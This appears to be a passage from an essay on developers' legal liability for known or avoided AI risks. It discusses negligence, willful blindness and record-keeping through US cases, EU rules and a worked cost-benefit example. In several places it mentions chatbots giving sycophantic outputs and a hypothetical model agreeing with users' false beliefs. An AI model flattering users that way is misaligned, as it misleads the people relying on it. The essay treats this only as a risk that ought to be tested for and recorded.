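A company lawyer who reads these cases might advise engineers not to list the harms they expect, because the list could turn a negligence claim into a recklessness claim. Ford's knowledge of the danger counted against it in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), where a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Pinto's fuel tank. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger, and fixes would have cost a few dollars per car.

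Jurors may also punish a developer for having analyzed the risk. In an experiment that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors were harsher on companies that had carefully weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. If real juries behave like this, a developer that estimates 40 injuries and decides against a fix risks a harsher verdict than one that never made the estimate, even if both release the same model.

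But ignorance protects a company from only some of these claims. It is no defence to negligence if a careful developer would have known, and it is irrelevant to whether a design is defective. American courts hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and require them to follow research and test their products. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. A company that received this letter would struggle to argue that it had not been told of the problem.

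The decision not to test can be negligent by Hand's comparison. Suppose the company had skipped the test that revealed the 9% rate. Given the published research, it should have put the chance of a problem this serious at about one in four. A $20,000 test would have had an 80% chance of revealing it, and the fix would then have saved $2 million for $300,000. On average the test was worth

0.25 × 0.8 × ($2,000,000 − $300,000) = $340,000

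or 17 times its cost.

Deliberately avoiding knowledge of a harm is legally worse than failing to think of it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the United States Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Other areas of law apply the same idea. A manager who reads the research on sycophancy, suspects that a new reward will cause it and cancels the test to avoid a record of the result would fit this description quite well. If the manager had never thought about sycophancy, the description would not fit, but the company could still be negligent.

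Legislators can make developers less afraid to keep records by protecting some of them from use in court. In American federal courts, claimants generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective, since otherwise companies might hesitate to make repairs. California's version of this rule covers negligence but, since a 1974 decision, not strict product liability. Plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases may therefore be able to use OpenAI's later improvements against the company. Neither version protects a risk assessment written before the harm. Narrowly protecting such assessments might encourage developers to write honest ones, but it would also hide the best evidence of recklessness from the people who were hurt.

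European law penalises missing records, so a developer that sells in Europe gains little by not keeping them. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their risk management. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

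A good record can also help the defence. It might show that the team expected the model to agree more with false beliefs, set a limit before testing, found the model over the limit and delayed the launch until a training penalty brought it under. If someone is still hurt, the company can use the record to show that it took reasonable care, although this won't defeat a claim that doesn't require proof of fault. Lawyers for the company in the example would have helped it more by asking for the two weeks. Its record is the most damaging kind, because the company wrote down both the risk and the remedy and then launched without the remedy.
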